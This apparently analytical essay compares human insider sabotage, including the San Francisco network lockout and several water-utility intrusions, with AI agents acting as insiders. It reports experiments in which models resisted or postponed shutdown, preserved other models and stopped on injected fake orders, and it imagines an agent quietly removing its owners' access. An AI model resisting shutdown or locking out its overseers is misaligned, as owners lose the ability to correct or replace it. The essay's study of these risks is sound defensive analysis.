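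Gallot also expects agents to collude with one another without any outsider compromising them. A human conspirator, by contrast, has to approach colleagues one by one, and any of them may report him. Financial Express mentions the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which involved over a thousand OpenAI agents. The attack is strong evidence that agents can act together in large numbers. But all of these agents belonged to one company, so it doesn't show the same fault causing harm at many unconnected customers, which the scale view predicts.

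A shared fault might not cause harm everywhere at once. One customer's agent may only summarize documents, while another's can delete databases, and the fault may need a trigger that most agents never encounter. Sharing a model also has an advantage: once one customer discovers the fault, the supplier can correct or withdraw the model for all of them, whereas no one can do that for greed in human administrators. Nobody knows the base rate of human insiders, which weakens the claim that they are rare.

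### The "agentic insider threat"

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* gives a more technical version of the scale view. It uses "agentic insider threat" to mean an agent that passes its tests and goes wrong only in use, even if nobody has attacked it. The survey sorts 116 research papers by the part of the system at risk and by how quickly the harm appears. Its categories include faults in a model's weights (the numbers set by training) or training data, and harm with no distinct attack. A fault in the weights is present in every copy of the model the supplier distributes.

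Tests miss such an agent by definition, so the survey's claim that they can't detect it doesn't show how good tests are. If tests caught 99 of every 100 faulty models, only the one they missed would meet the definition. To find out how good the tests are, someone would have to plant faults in some models, have testers check all of them without knowing which are faulty, and count the misses.

According to the survey, no benchmark it reviewed evaluates threats that build up across sessions or lie in the model itself. If so, nobody has measured how well tests detect these threats, which doesn't show that the tests fail. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the survey's classification of BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for eight ways of planting hidden behaviour in a model, as covering threats that lie in the model. A single author did all the sorting and nobody independently repeated it, so the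 gaps the survey reports are best read as approximate.

The survey also argues that a control in one part of an agent system can't detect an attack on another part, so an identity system would not detect a fault in the model's weights. This is a fair objection to relying on permissions alone, but permissions can limit the harm from a fault they don't detect, because they block the same actions whatever the agent's intent.

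Nadella would address shared faults by using several models. NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) reports his view that no single model should be the sole basis for an important outcome or the only check on its own work, although he accepts that different models can still make the same errors. Business Today's *Satya Nadella flags 'black box' AI risks* reports that he also warns against "nested black boxes", in which one opaque model monitors another.

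Nine days later his company announced Guardian Agents, AI agents that monitor other AI agents. Mynavi News explains that they are needed because security staff can't follow up every alert from thousands or hundreds of thousands of agents. Microsoft leaves policies and approval conditions to people and surrounds the agents with fixed controls that don't depend on a model's judgment. Those controls matter most if the guardian and the agent it watches run on the same model, because a fault that misleads the agent may also keep the guardian from noticing the problem.

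### The questions in dispute

People who hold any of the four views can agree that organizations should limit an agent's access, record what it does and be able to cut it off. Where they disagree or would act differently depends on the answers to eight questions.

1. **Can an owner take control back from an administrator who refuses?** On the access view, the owner mainly needs a second set of working rights. The personnel view also looks to persuasion and punishment, which may move a person and have no obvious hold on an agent.
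2. **Does removing an insider end the danger?** A dismissed employee may still know a password. On the scale view, removing one agent also leaves the same model at work elsewhere.
3. **How much harm can an insider do by copying what they may read?** This is difficult for the access view, because an analyst or agent that can't read the files can't do the job.
4. **Does one insider's harm grow with the number of customers reached?** If a single employee of a supplier can already harm thousands of customers, wide reach is not peculiar to AI.
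5. **Can outsiders turn a trusted insider?** Martin and Mercer treat bribery and prompt injection as two forms of outside influence. The comparison is useful only if similar defences work against both.
6. **Do screening, deterrence and warning signs work?** The personnel view has the most at stake here. If these measures do little to stop people, there is less reason to adapt them for models.
7. **Do AI agents misuse access without being told to?** If agents only make mistakes or fall for tricks, the access view can mostly ignore motive. An agent with aims of its own might look for a way around the limits.
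8. **Do safeguards against one insider hold against many copies of one model?** A two-person rule assumes that the two approvers won't fail in the same way at the same time, and the scale view denies this for two copies of one model.

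## Can an owner take control back from an administrator who refuses?

For twelve days in July 2008, San Francisco could use its main computer network but could not change it, because the engineer Terry Childs would not hand over the passwords. The California Court of Appeal described the events in *People v. Childs* (available on FindLaw), its October 2013 opinion upholding his conviction. The opinion also covers the period when Childs still shared the passwords with colleagues, and so explains how the city came to depend on him.

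### How the city came to depend on one engineer

Childs was the principal network engineer in the city's technology department. In 2005 the department assigned him to build FiberWAN, a fibre-optic network that would carry email, databases and internet access for most city departments. He had lobbied to do the work himself instead of leaving it to Cisco, whose devices the network used. At first his assistant, Glacier Ybanez, also had the administrative password, and the other engineers could see the network's configurations, the settings that control how each device handles traffic.

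Ybanez then spent many months on another assignment. When he returned in March or April 2007, his password no longer worked and the backup configurations were gone from the engineers' shared server. Childs refused to let him back in, fearing that Ybanez would give the codes to management. Ybanez replied that he would if asked, because the codes did not belong to him. From then on, only Childs had administrative access.

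His manager, Herbert Tong, found out in May 2007, when a department had trouble reaching a state database while Childs was away without his phone or laptop. Ybanez had to tell Tong that he couldn't get into the network to fix it. Tong understood the danger of relying on one person, but he was under pressure to finish FiberWAN. Childs was working hard on it, and Tong feared that Childs would slow down if challenged. Tong hoped to finish in six to nine months and then move Childs to other work. If he still lacked the password by then, he thought, a recovery feature in the equipment would let a new administrator set another one.

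When Childs took extended leave, he gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong later handed it back unopened to show that he had not used them, so he never learned whether they worked.

In December 2007 Tong agreed to give up part of the recovery feature he was counting on. A power cut at the city's Human Services Agency had wiped the configurations from its FiberWAN device because Childs had stored them only in memory that loses its contents without power. When the agency's security officer complained, Childs said he wanted to stop anyone from plugging into the device and using password recovery to get the configurations. He offered to disable password recovery instead. The security officer and Tong accepted, and Childs soon disabled it on the devices in every department.

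He could not disable password recovery on the network's core routers, so he erased their permanent configurations. Anyone who restarted one to recover the password would find the router blank. Tong had told him not to run devices this way and did not know that he had done so throughout the network.

By February 2008 the first phase of the project was nearly complete and Tong had changed his mind. He ordered Childs to give Ybanez access for a police project, and later to give Tong himself the passwords. Childs refused both orders. He said that nobody else was capable of running the network and that he had copyrighted its configurations as his own work. In May, after the department warned staff of possible layoffs, he told a coworker that he wasn't worried, because "I have the keys to the kingdom." He later said this was a joke about his skill.

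On 20 June a new security manager arrived unannounced to inventory the equipment. Childs ranted at her and photographed her, and she locked herself in an office. Tong had known for about a year that Childs was the only person with administrative access, but Tong's boss, Richard Robinson, learned this only after the incident.

### The meeting of 9 July and the lockout

The department decided to reassign Childs, and its managers met twice with personnel officials, city lawyers and the police to discuss how to get the passwords from him. On 8 July, the day of the second meeting, Childs disabled the console ports on all five core routers. These are the physical sockets through which an engineer can log in when other methods fail. The next morning he set the routers to accept administrator logins from only one computer. He testified that he did this because he would be working away from the data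 centre that day and wanted access from there.

Robinson met Childs on 9 July with a speakerphone open to the data centre, where Tong and Cisco staff were waiting to test any password he gave. Childs first claimed he no longer had access. He then gave passwords that did not work, and told Robinson that management was not qualified to have the real ones. He also said there were no backup configurations, although he had a copy in his backpack. A police inspector joined the meeting, warned him that refusing could be a crime and pleaded with him to cooperate. Childs testified that after the warning he gave up access to the police department's network, but he kept the codes for FiberWAN.

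The city suspended Childs, and police arrested him on 12 July, but the city still could not get back into its network. Staff and outside consultants first tried methods that would not interrupt service, and by 17 July they had moved on to riskier ones. None had worked by 21 July, when Childs, through his lawyer, gave Mayor Gavin Newsom the passwords and backups. By then the dispute was public, and Childs said he wanted to be able to prove that he had handed over access.

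No department lost service during the lockout. A router directs traffic using the configurations in its memory, and it needs an administrator only to inspect or change them. More than 65 departments could still send email, but the city could not diagnose faults, add two departments that were due to join, or remove Childs as administrator. A power cut would also have erased the configurations from the network's memory, so the city had to postpone one that building maintenance required on 19 July.

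The city's one way to regain control without Childs was to wipe the routers and rebuild their configurations. An expert estimated that this would cost $300,000, and services might have been down for days. Childs could hold out because the city depended too heavily on the network to accept such an outage.

### What Childs said in his defence

Childs admitted most of these acts at his trial. He said he was protecting the network from managers who were careless about security, and some of the evidence supports him. A defence expert testified that managers generally shouldn't have administrative access, and three experts thought it unwise to give out a password over a speakerphone. The prosecution argued that he had not mentioned security when he made his decisions, but he had cited it to the Human Services Agency in December 2007. He also pointed out that the network never stopped working. He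 saw this as an employment dispute that the city had made worse by ambushing him.

The defence works better for Robinson than for Ybanez, who was a network engineer and had passed the background check that Childs avoided because of his past convictions. It also doesn't explain the false passwords. And when Childs applied for copyright, he had sent the locations of some network devices to the Library of Congress, where any member of the public could read them. He testified that he did not know the documents would be public. The prosecution argued that he wanted to make himself impossible to dismiss. He may have wanted that and also believed he was protecting the network.

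The jury convicted him of knowingly denying computer services to an authorized user, and in August 2010 the judge sentenced him to four years in prison. On appeal he argued that the law was meant for outside hackers. The appeal judges held that this offence also covers people with lawful access, and they rejected as absurd the idea that he had the city's permission to lock it out.

In May 2011 the trial court ordered Childs to pay the city $1,485,791 in restitution. He accepted that he owed $379,861, the cost of trying to regain access before 21 July. He disputed the other $1.1 million, which paid for a new security system and an investigation into whether he could still reach the city's data. He argued that the city would have spent this money even if he had handed over the passwords and resigned. The judges replied that the city did not have to wait for him to break in before it protected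 itself. About three-quarters of the restitution was for work the city needed even after it had its passwords back.

### Two administrators who left code behind

Davis Lu was a software developer in Beachwood, Ohio, for a company that The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) identifies as Eaton. After a reorganization in 2018 reduced his duties and access, he began to sabotage the company's systems. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*, he planted code that crashed servers, and he deleted coworkers' profile files. He also wrote a program that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account.

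Thousands of users around the world were locked out on 9 September 2019, when Eaton put Lu on leave and asked for his laptop. His sabotage cost the company hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lu had searched online for ways to hide processes and delete files quickly, which the Justice Department took as a sign that he meant to obstruct the repair. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August.

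Rajendrasinh Makwana was a contract engineer at the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, with access to almost 5,000 servers, according to Dark Reading. The company fired him on 24 October 2008 because he had changed server settings without authorization. He handed in his equipment and badge and went back to his workstation to finish the day. Raw Story (2010) reports that his administrative access kept working until that evening and that he used the afternoon to write a destructive script.

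Makwana hid a script in a routine program. The script would have spread across the network on 31 January 2009 and destroyed all of Fannie Mae's data, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Maryland UNIX Engineer Convicted of Attempting to Destroy Fannie Mae Data*. A senior engineer found it after five days. Makwana was sentenced to 41 months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years in Prison* (2010).

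| Administrator | Access | Trigger | Damage | What restored control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terry Childs, San Francisco | Sole administrative access to the city network | His reassignment | No outage, but twelve days without control and a large bill | Childs handed over the passwords |
| Davis Lu, Eaton | A developer's access to company servers | Eaton disabled his account | A lockout that affected thousands of users | The Justice Department did not say |
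| Rajendrasinh Makwana, Fannie Mae | Administrative access to almost 5,000 servers | His dismissal, though the script was to run three months later | None, because the script never ran | An engineer found the script in time |

The cases of Lu and Makwana support opposite conclusions about how quickly to cut off an administrator's access. Fannie Mae could have prevented Makwana's script by cutting off his access before telling him he was fired. But at Eaton, cutting off Lu's access set off the harm. An employer usually can't know which kind of administrator it has, so it needs a way back into its systems before it disables anyone's account. In San Francisco, a second administrator's password would have been enough, provided Childs could not change it. Eaton would have needed an emergency account that Lu's code could not lock.

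### How recovery gets harder

San Francisco's position worsened over more than a year, though Tong's decisions to wait were understandable when he made them. He waited partly to avoid the risks of confronting Childs, which in May 2007 might have delayed an important project. But waiting made a confrontation riskier, because by February 2008 the city depended on the network much more and password recovery no longer worked. Tong's plan also depended on a recovery feature that he never tested.

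Childs could have brought this about without a long-term plan. He gave a security reason for disabling password recovery, and two other people found it convincing. The opinion does not establish whether or when he decided to make himself irreplaceable.

Such lockouts seem to be rare. According to the prosecution's evidence, fewer than one in a thousand Cisco networks worldwide needed the kind of intervention that FiberWAN did. That figure probably leaves out owners who, like Tong in 2007, knew about the problem but hoped it would go away instead of asking for help.

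An AI agent could put an owner in the same position without refusing anything. An agent that maintains a company's servers might close a login route after each security warning and give a sensible explanation each time. After a year, the staff might have no way in except through the agent. They would discover this only when the agent failed or they wanted to replace it.

### Do AI models allow people to shut them down?

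Researchers have mostly tested whether a model stops when someone wants it to, which is simpler than a handover. One theoretical reason to doubt that it will is that an agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that these may outweigh the advantage of continuing. The theory is a good reason to run tests, but it can't predict how often a model will resist.

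In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

In those runs, the model had no instruction to allow the shutdown. When the user's instructions included one, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 reached 2% when the instructions put shutdown above every other instruction. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports a higher maximum of 97%, even with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. It adds that models resisted more when the researchers moved the instruction into the system prompt, which holds the developer's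 standing instructions and normally outranks the user's. That placement may explain why Perez's figure is higher than Thorstad's.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied the same setting in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown had priority. Thorstad reports that it also disappeared when the team told models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and install something more capable. A model that wanted to survive would have had more reason to resist after hearing that.

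The ambiguity objection is strong evidence against a survival instinct in these models. It is less reassuring to an owner, because the agent has not stopped, even if it kept going only to finish its work. Childs, too, said he was protecting the network he had built. But instructions are much easier to correct than an employee's view of his managers. A company can put the rule about shutdown in every agent's instructions and test whether the agents follow it.

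Thorstad also objects that the experiment used one kind of task, with no serious harm at stake, and that once the instructions were clear, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. But he is mainly asking whether such results make an existential catastrophe more likely, and a company that wants its servers back can reasonably act on much weaker evidence.

### The newest results

Models sometimes have good reason to doubt an order to stop, because it may be a prompt injection. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models a way to check the order's digital signature. They inserted orders to stop into recorded programming work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The rate never exceeded 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol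 or Anthropic's Fable 5.

The table gives the results for the tasks with the 3.6% rate. The last two columns come from smaller tests without a signature check. In the last column, the order was fake and appeared in a file or query result that the model read.

| Model | Did not stop (signature check available) | Did not stop (no check) | Stopped for a fake order (no check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
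| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature check, the models that rarely ignored real stop orders were mostly the easiest to stop with fake ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, so an outsider could have halted its work by getting a line of text into a file. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fakes but also 23% of the real orders. With the check available, it ignored none of the real orders on these tasks. Owners should decide how an agent can recognize a valid order before they need to give one.

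Systems sometimes failed to comply even after verifying that the order was genuine. In the sessions with real developers, about 61% of the failures to comply came after verification. In one test, Kimi K3 verified the order and then asked to postpone the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it.

In the tests without a signature check, the models neither stopped nor objected in 77% of their failures, and in most of these cases they carried on with the task. An owner who watched only for refusals would have missed most of the failures, so it is safer to check whether the agent's activity has ended.

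These rates are far below those in the maths experiment, but they don't show that newer models have improved by that much. A model in the maths experiment could interfere with the shutdown script, whereas in the newer tests the researchers blocked the model's commands and recorded only its response to a single order. Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent which persuaded its operator never to order a shutdown would get a perfect score. Childs would have done well on such a test until February 2008, when Tong ordered him to share access.

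Some AI models also acted to preserve other models in a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026). The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this from human behaviour or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If so, a company that makes one AI agent the backup administrator for another should check that the backup will help remove the first.

### Which view the evidence favours

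Stopping an administrator does not give the owner control. Childs was under arrest for nine days before San Francisco could get back into its network. An AI agent might obey an order to shut down and still leave its owner without a password or a working backup. None of the shutdown experiments described here tested whether an agent would hand over control of a system.

An owner could also be locked out when a supplier withdraws a model. In June 2026 a US government order barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not finish restoring access until 1 July. Any customer that relied on one of them as its only administrator would have been locked out until it found another way in, even though nothing suggests that the models resisted.

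Perez also used two language models to classify reports of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could in principle have stopped an AI agent, they usually lacked the technical means, whereas for harms such as fraud and deepfakes they usually lacked the legal authority. The incidents cover many kinds of AI, so the 80% doesn't measure how often AI systems resist being stopped. Perez concludes that owners need limits and controls that work without an agent's cooperation.

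The human cases mostly support the access view. San Francisco had neither a second working password nor a backup outside Childs's control, and it would have needed both whether he was protecting the network or his job. The personnel view has some support too, since the city got its passwords back because Childs changed his mind. He may have done so partly because he was in custody with bail set at $5 million, and an owner can't put that kind of pressure on an AI agent.

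San Francisco began with shared passwords and backups and then lost them, which is a problem for the access view. An owner's independent access is little help if the administrator can remove it or persuade a manager to give it up. Someone outside the administrator's control has to keep that access and test it regularly.

A trial lasting several months could settle much of this. Researchers could let AI agents run test networks with permission to change the security settings, then order a handover and time how long the owner takes to regain control, with and without the agent's help. If owners with independent access always regained control quickly, whichever model they used, then motive would matter little here, as the access view holds. But if some models kept giving plausible reasons to remove that access, and managers kept approving the removal, owners would also need to know which models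 tend to do this before giving a model the job.

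## Does removing an insider end the danger?

After San Francisco recovered its passwords, it paid investigators to find out whether Terry Childs could still reach its data. Cases at several water and sewage utilities suggest that this was worth checking. Former workers there used access that nobody had revoked to get back into the control systems and tamper with them. An AI agent can leave similar access behind when its owner retires it.

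### How a utility controls its pumps remotely

A water utility's pumps and valves may be spread over a whole district, so its staff control most of them remotely. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (Hassanzadeh, Rasekh and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which a small computer at each site reads the sensors and switches the pumps on and off. It exchanges messages by cable, radio, telephone or internet with a central station, where operators watch the readings and send commands. Engineers call this a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. Most of the devices can't encrypt messages or control who has access, so anyone who can send a correctly formatted command may be able to stop a pump.

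### Maroochy Shire, 2000

Maroochy Shire, north of Brisbane in Australia, had 142 sewage pumping stations. A contractor, Hunter Watertech, installed a small computer, the PDS Compact 500, in each one and linked them by private radio to two monitoring computers. Vitek Boden supervised the work on site for about two years, then resigned in December 1999 after a disagreement with the company. He asked the shire council for a job. The council told him to ask again later, then turned him down in January 2000.

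Until late January the system had never recorded more than three or four faults a day, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) on the case. Then the number rose sharply. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. The council suspected that the new system had been installed badly. Hunter Watertech's engineers reinstalled the software and checked everything, but the pump settings kept changing. The engineers couldn't see why, because the system kept no log and showed little more than whether a pump was running or a tank was full.

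In early February, Hunter Watertech finally installed a program to record the radio traffic. Abrams and Weiss, drawing on the court record in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, describe how an employee called Yager used the program. The disruptive messages seemed to come from station 14, but he went there and found it working properly. He renumbered the real station as 3, so any message that still came from "station 14" had to be false. On 16 March he blocked the false station for a while. The intruder then briefly shut Yager's computer out of the network and carried on as station 1.

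By now the engineers knew a person was responsible, but they didn't know who and couldn't keep him out. The central computer lost control of some stations, and the council sent workers to run the pumps by hand. The workers couldn't keep up, and on 26 March a station overflowed. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran through more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and into a tidal canal. An environmental official said marine life died and the creek turned black.

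On the evening of 23 April someone disabled the alarms at four stations while posing as station 4. At about ten o'clock police stopped Boden's car near one of the network's radio repeaters. Inside they found a laptop, a two-way radio tuned to the network's frequencies and a Compact 500 set to identify itself as station 4. The Compact 500's serial number showed that it belonged with Hunter Watertech. The laptop held the company's program for changing station settings, last used at 9:31 that night. Boden told police that everything in the car was his and later wrote to ask for it back.

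He argued in court that a malfunction or an error by council staff could have produced some of the messages. The jury convicted him on 30 counts, including serious environmental harm and two counts of stealing, and the judge sentenced him to two years in prison. The appeal court set aside six of the convictions in May 2002 but left the sentence unchanged, according to the case history at Queensland Judgments, although Abrams and Weiss list the appeal as rejected.

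The tampering stopped when Boden was arrested, but the accumulated problems kept faults above their normal level until October. The council spent A$176,000 on repairs, monitoring, clean-up and extra security, and Hunter Watertech spent more than A$500,000. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that the court ordered Boden to pay the council $13,111.

### Where the accounts of Maroochy disagree

Published figures for the spill vary widely. Idaho National Laboratory gives 211,337 gallons (800,000 litres), and Hassanzadeh and colleagues give nearly a million litres. Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul* gives "millions of litres". PostQuantum's *Maroochy Shire Wastewater Plant Compromised* gives 264,000 litres, but a million litres is about 264,000 US gallons, so someone probably converted the figure to gallons and left the unit as litres. The two most detailed studies both give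 800,000 litres, though they may share a source.

Sources disagree about when the attack began. Idaho National Laboratory dates it from late January. In the court record the offences begin on 9 February, and Abrams and Weiss write that the counts on which the jury convicted Boden concerned intrusions from about 28 February, the day someone reloaded most of the software on his laptop. The difference matters to the argument because some of the January faults may have been real installation problems. If so, the engineers who blamed the installation were partly right, and those faults made the sabotage harder to recognize.

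Accounts also differ on how police caught Boden. Abrams and Weiss attribute the arrest to a chance traffic stop in one passage but write in another that he was already under surveillance. Computerwoche, reporting on a talk by the water service's operations coordinator, credits private investigators who told the police where he was. Abrams and Weiss think his motive was revenge on the council and his former employer, while OODA Loop (2004) reports that he hoped the council would hire him as a consultant to clean up the pollution. The council would have needed the same protection whichever motive he had.

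### What Boden still had

Boden had no account for the council to close. The council's radio network accepted commands from any device that gave a station's number, and Abrams and Weiss found that it had no cyber security defences. Boden needed only the radio, the small computer, the program and his knowledge of the system. Witnesses testified that the intruder knew more about the system than even the council's technical staff were likely to know.

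If Hunter Watertech had checked its equipment against its records when Boden resigned, it could have noticed that a Compact 500 was missing and recovered it. The council couldn't easily have done this itself, because it had never employed him and its contract with Hunter Watertech didn't adequately cover the company's security responsibilities. Nobody could take back Boden's knowledge of the system, but that knowledge wouldn't have been enough to control it if the network had checked whether commands came from a real station.

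### Kansas, Discovery Bay and Tehama-Colusa

Wyatt Travnichek worked for the Post Rock Rural Water District in Kansas, which supplies about 1,500 customers. His duties included logging in remotely to monitor the plant after hours, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Kansas Man Pleads Guilty to Water Facility Tampering*. He resigned in January 2019. On the evening of 27 March he logged in from his phone, shut down the plant and turned off one of its filters. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) on the Kansas attack explains that staff shared the login and the district had not changed it after he left.

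An alert for suspicious logins would probably not have caught Travnichek, because several people used the account and remote access was routine. Operators probably realized something was wrong only when the plant stopped, and it is not known how long they took to notice. A customer service specialist at the utility said the drinking water was unaffected. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Kansas Man Indicted* quotes a federal investigator as saying that Travnichek had "threatened the safety and health of an entire community". Both may be right, since he interrupted the cleaning and disinfection of the water but apparently not for long enough to affect anyone.

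The indictment alleged that Travnichek meant to harm the district. He told investigators he had been too drunk to remember what happened, according to the radio station KMAN (2021). He pleaded guilty to tampering with a public water system and to reckless damage to a computer, under an agreement that called for a year in jail. His state of mind is therefore uncertain, but the district could have kept him out by changing a password.

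Rambler Gallo had worked for a Massachusetts company that ran the water treatment plant in Discovery Bay, California, which serves 15,000 residents. In 2021, nearly five weeks after he resigned, he used remote-access software he had installed on his own computer and the company's network to uninstall the plant's main operating and monitoring system, according to Hoodline's *Ex-Tracy Techie Gets House Arrest for Digital Sabotage* (2024). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tracy Resident Charged With Computer Attack On Discovery Bay Water Treatment Facility* adds that he then turned off the servers the system ran on. He pleaded guilty to damaging a protected computer, and in May 2024 a judge sentenced him to six months of home confinement and three years of probation.

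The difference between Travnichek's case and Gallo's matters for agents. In Travnichek's case, the Kansas district knew about its shared login and only had to change it. Gallo had set up his own access, and an employer that checks the accounts it issued can overlook software an employee installed himself.

The Tehama-Colusa canals in California carry irrigation water to farms. In August 2007 an electrical supervisor responsible for the canal authority's computers installed unauthorized software on its SCADA system and damaged the computer that diverts water from the Sacramento River. The intrusion cost the authority more than $5,000, but staff could still operate the canals by hand.

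Hassanzadeh and colleagues call him a former supervisor but add that he was reportedly still an employee at the time. If he was, he didn't need leftover access, and his case is ordinary sabotage by a current employee. They also report a sentence of ten years in prison and a fine. That would be very harsh for $5,000 of damage, given that Boden got two years, so it may be the maximum penalty rather than the actual sentence.

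Even promptly closing a leaver's own account may not keep them out. Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe a former chief financial officer of a wastewater district in Key Largo, Florida, who got into its computers with other employees' passwords after the district decided not to renew his contract. An IT manager found out during a routine check of the email system. They also describe an engineer who was fired by a maker of smart water meters in November 2013. Within weeks he was tampering with the stations that collect meter readings, helped by a default password. Investigators traced later intrusions to his home internet address, but they couldn't link him to earlier ones because the login records, like the records in Maroochy, started too late.

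### Oldsmar, where there may have been no intruder

On 5 February 2021 an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw his mouse cursor move by itself. He wasn't worried, since supervisors often watched the system remotely. That afternoon the cursor moved again and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that controls acidity, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator changed it back immediately. Officials said the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the drinking water and that alarms were in place, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) on Oldsmar.

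The laboratory treats the Oldsmar incident as an attack by someone who exploited weaknesses such as shared passwords. That account is now disputed, because an employee may have made the change by mistake. Oldsmar should therefore not count as a case of leftover access, or even as a confirmed attack.

A similar alarm in Illinois in 2011 was certainly false. A pump burned out at a water plant, the logs showed a connection from abroad, and newspapers reported a cyberattack. The connection came from an authorized contractor on a personal trip to Russia, and the pump had simply failed, as it had several times before.

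In both incidents, people suspected a stranger when a colleague may have been responsible. Shared accounts make this error more likely because the log records which account was used, but not who used it. If an AI agent at a plant used the same login as the staff, investigators would have to consider the agent too. They might also make the opposite error and blame the agent for something a former employee did with the shared password.

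### What an AI agent can leave behind

Suppose a utility retires an AI agent that scheduled its pumps and closes the agent's account. The agent may still be able to affect the utility's systems through a token that stays valid until it expires or someone cancels it, or through a daily job it set up under a different account. The table compares such leftovers with what the human insiders kept.

| What remains | Former employee or contractor | Retired AI agent |
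|---|---|---|
| A working credential | The shared login in Kansas | A token that nobody cancelled, or a key that other software also uses |
| A separate way in | Gallo's remote-access software | A second account or key that the agent created during its work |
| Tools | Boden's radio and station computer | Scheduled jobs and code that the agent wrote |
| Knowledge | Boden's familiarity with the network | Saved notes and instructions that the next agent will read |
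| Others who can continue | None in these cases | Other running copies with the same credentials |

Many organizations seem poorly prepared to remove an agent's access when they retire it. Few in Postman's survey had a process for retiring agents, and many let agents share credentials with ordinary software. Shared credentials are harder to revoke because changing the key also stops every other program that uses it, so an administrator may delay the change for fear of breaking the billing system. Delinea's survey found that a session can also stay open after its credentials are cancelled.

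The surveys are weaker evidence than the court cases. An organization without a formal process may still cancel each agent's keys when it retires the agent. The surveys show that an agent's credentials could easily keep working after it is retired, as Travnichek's login did after his job ended. They don't show how often anyone has done harm with such credentials.

A retired agent is safer than a former employee in one respect, because it can't decide to try an old password when nobody is running it. Its leftover token is dangerous mainly because somebody else might find it, or because another program or agent is still using it. Code and scheduled jobs left behind by either can still do damage, because they run without any further decision. Davis Lu's code locked out thousands of users once Eaton disabled his account. A retired agent's code could cause damage even without malice, for example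 by adjusting pumps according to a timetable that the utility has since changed.

Knowledge is easier to remove from an agent than from a person. The utility can delete an agent's notes, whereas Hunter Watertech could not make Boden forget how the stations communicated. But the utility may want to keep the notes so that the next agent can work efficiently, and that agent would then inherit any password or bad instruction in them.

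Other copies of the model may keep running, a point central to the scale view. A copy at an unrelated company has no key to the utility's pumps, so it poses no direct threat to them. Copies inside the utility are a direct threat if they share the retired agent's credentials. If ten copies use one key, stopping one leaves nine with access. Cancelling the key would stop all ten from using it, but the utility would still have to check whether any of them held another.

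### Why the physical damage stayed limited

The Maroochy spill was serious for the people and wildlife near it, but its 800,000 litres were only about 2% of the sewage the system treated in an average day. The other confirmed cases did less physical damage. The utilities' defences only partly explain why the damage was limited.

Manual operation helped most at Tehama-Colusa, where it kept the canals usable. It worked less well in Maroochy, because the workers had too many stations to cover. An AI agent with access to the central computer could make this problem much worse, because it might send a bad command to all 142 stations within seconds. Boden had to drive around with his radio, which he did at least 46 times. If a crew needed half an hour at each station, ten crews would take about seven hours to reach them all. Manual control remains useful against an agent, but a utility has to plan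 for many simultaneous failures and keep enough staff who know how to run the pumps.

Slow processes protect a utility no matter who tampers with it. The Oldsmar plant had at least a day to correct the changed setting, whether a hacker or a clumsy employee had changed it. An AI agent couldn't make water move through the pipes any faster. But the delay helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and Boden disabled alarms. A utility that let one agent control both the chemical doses and the alarms would risk losing that protection.

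The human insiders also worked alone and may not have wanted to do more harm than they did. Boden perhaps wanted a contract, and Travnichek may not have had any clear purpose. There is no evidence that any of them tried to poison people and failed. The cases therefore can't show that the utilities would have withstood a determined attempt by a person or an AI agent. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that many incidents in the water sector go undetected or unreported, so there may also be worse or subtler cases.

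### Removing access as well as the insider

The access view does best on this question. A changed password would have kept Travnichek out whether or not he was angry or drunk, and removing the remote-access software would have stopped Gallo from using it. Neither utility needed to predict what a former worker might do. The same measures would work for an AI agent, whose motives are harder to judge than a person's.

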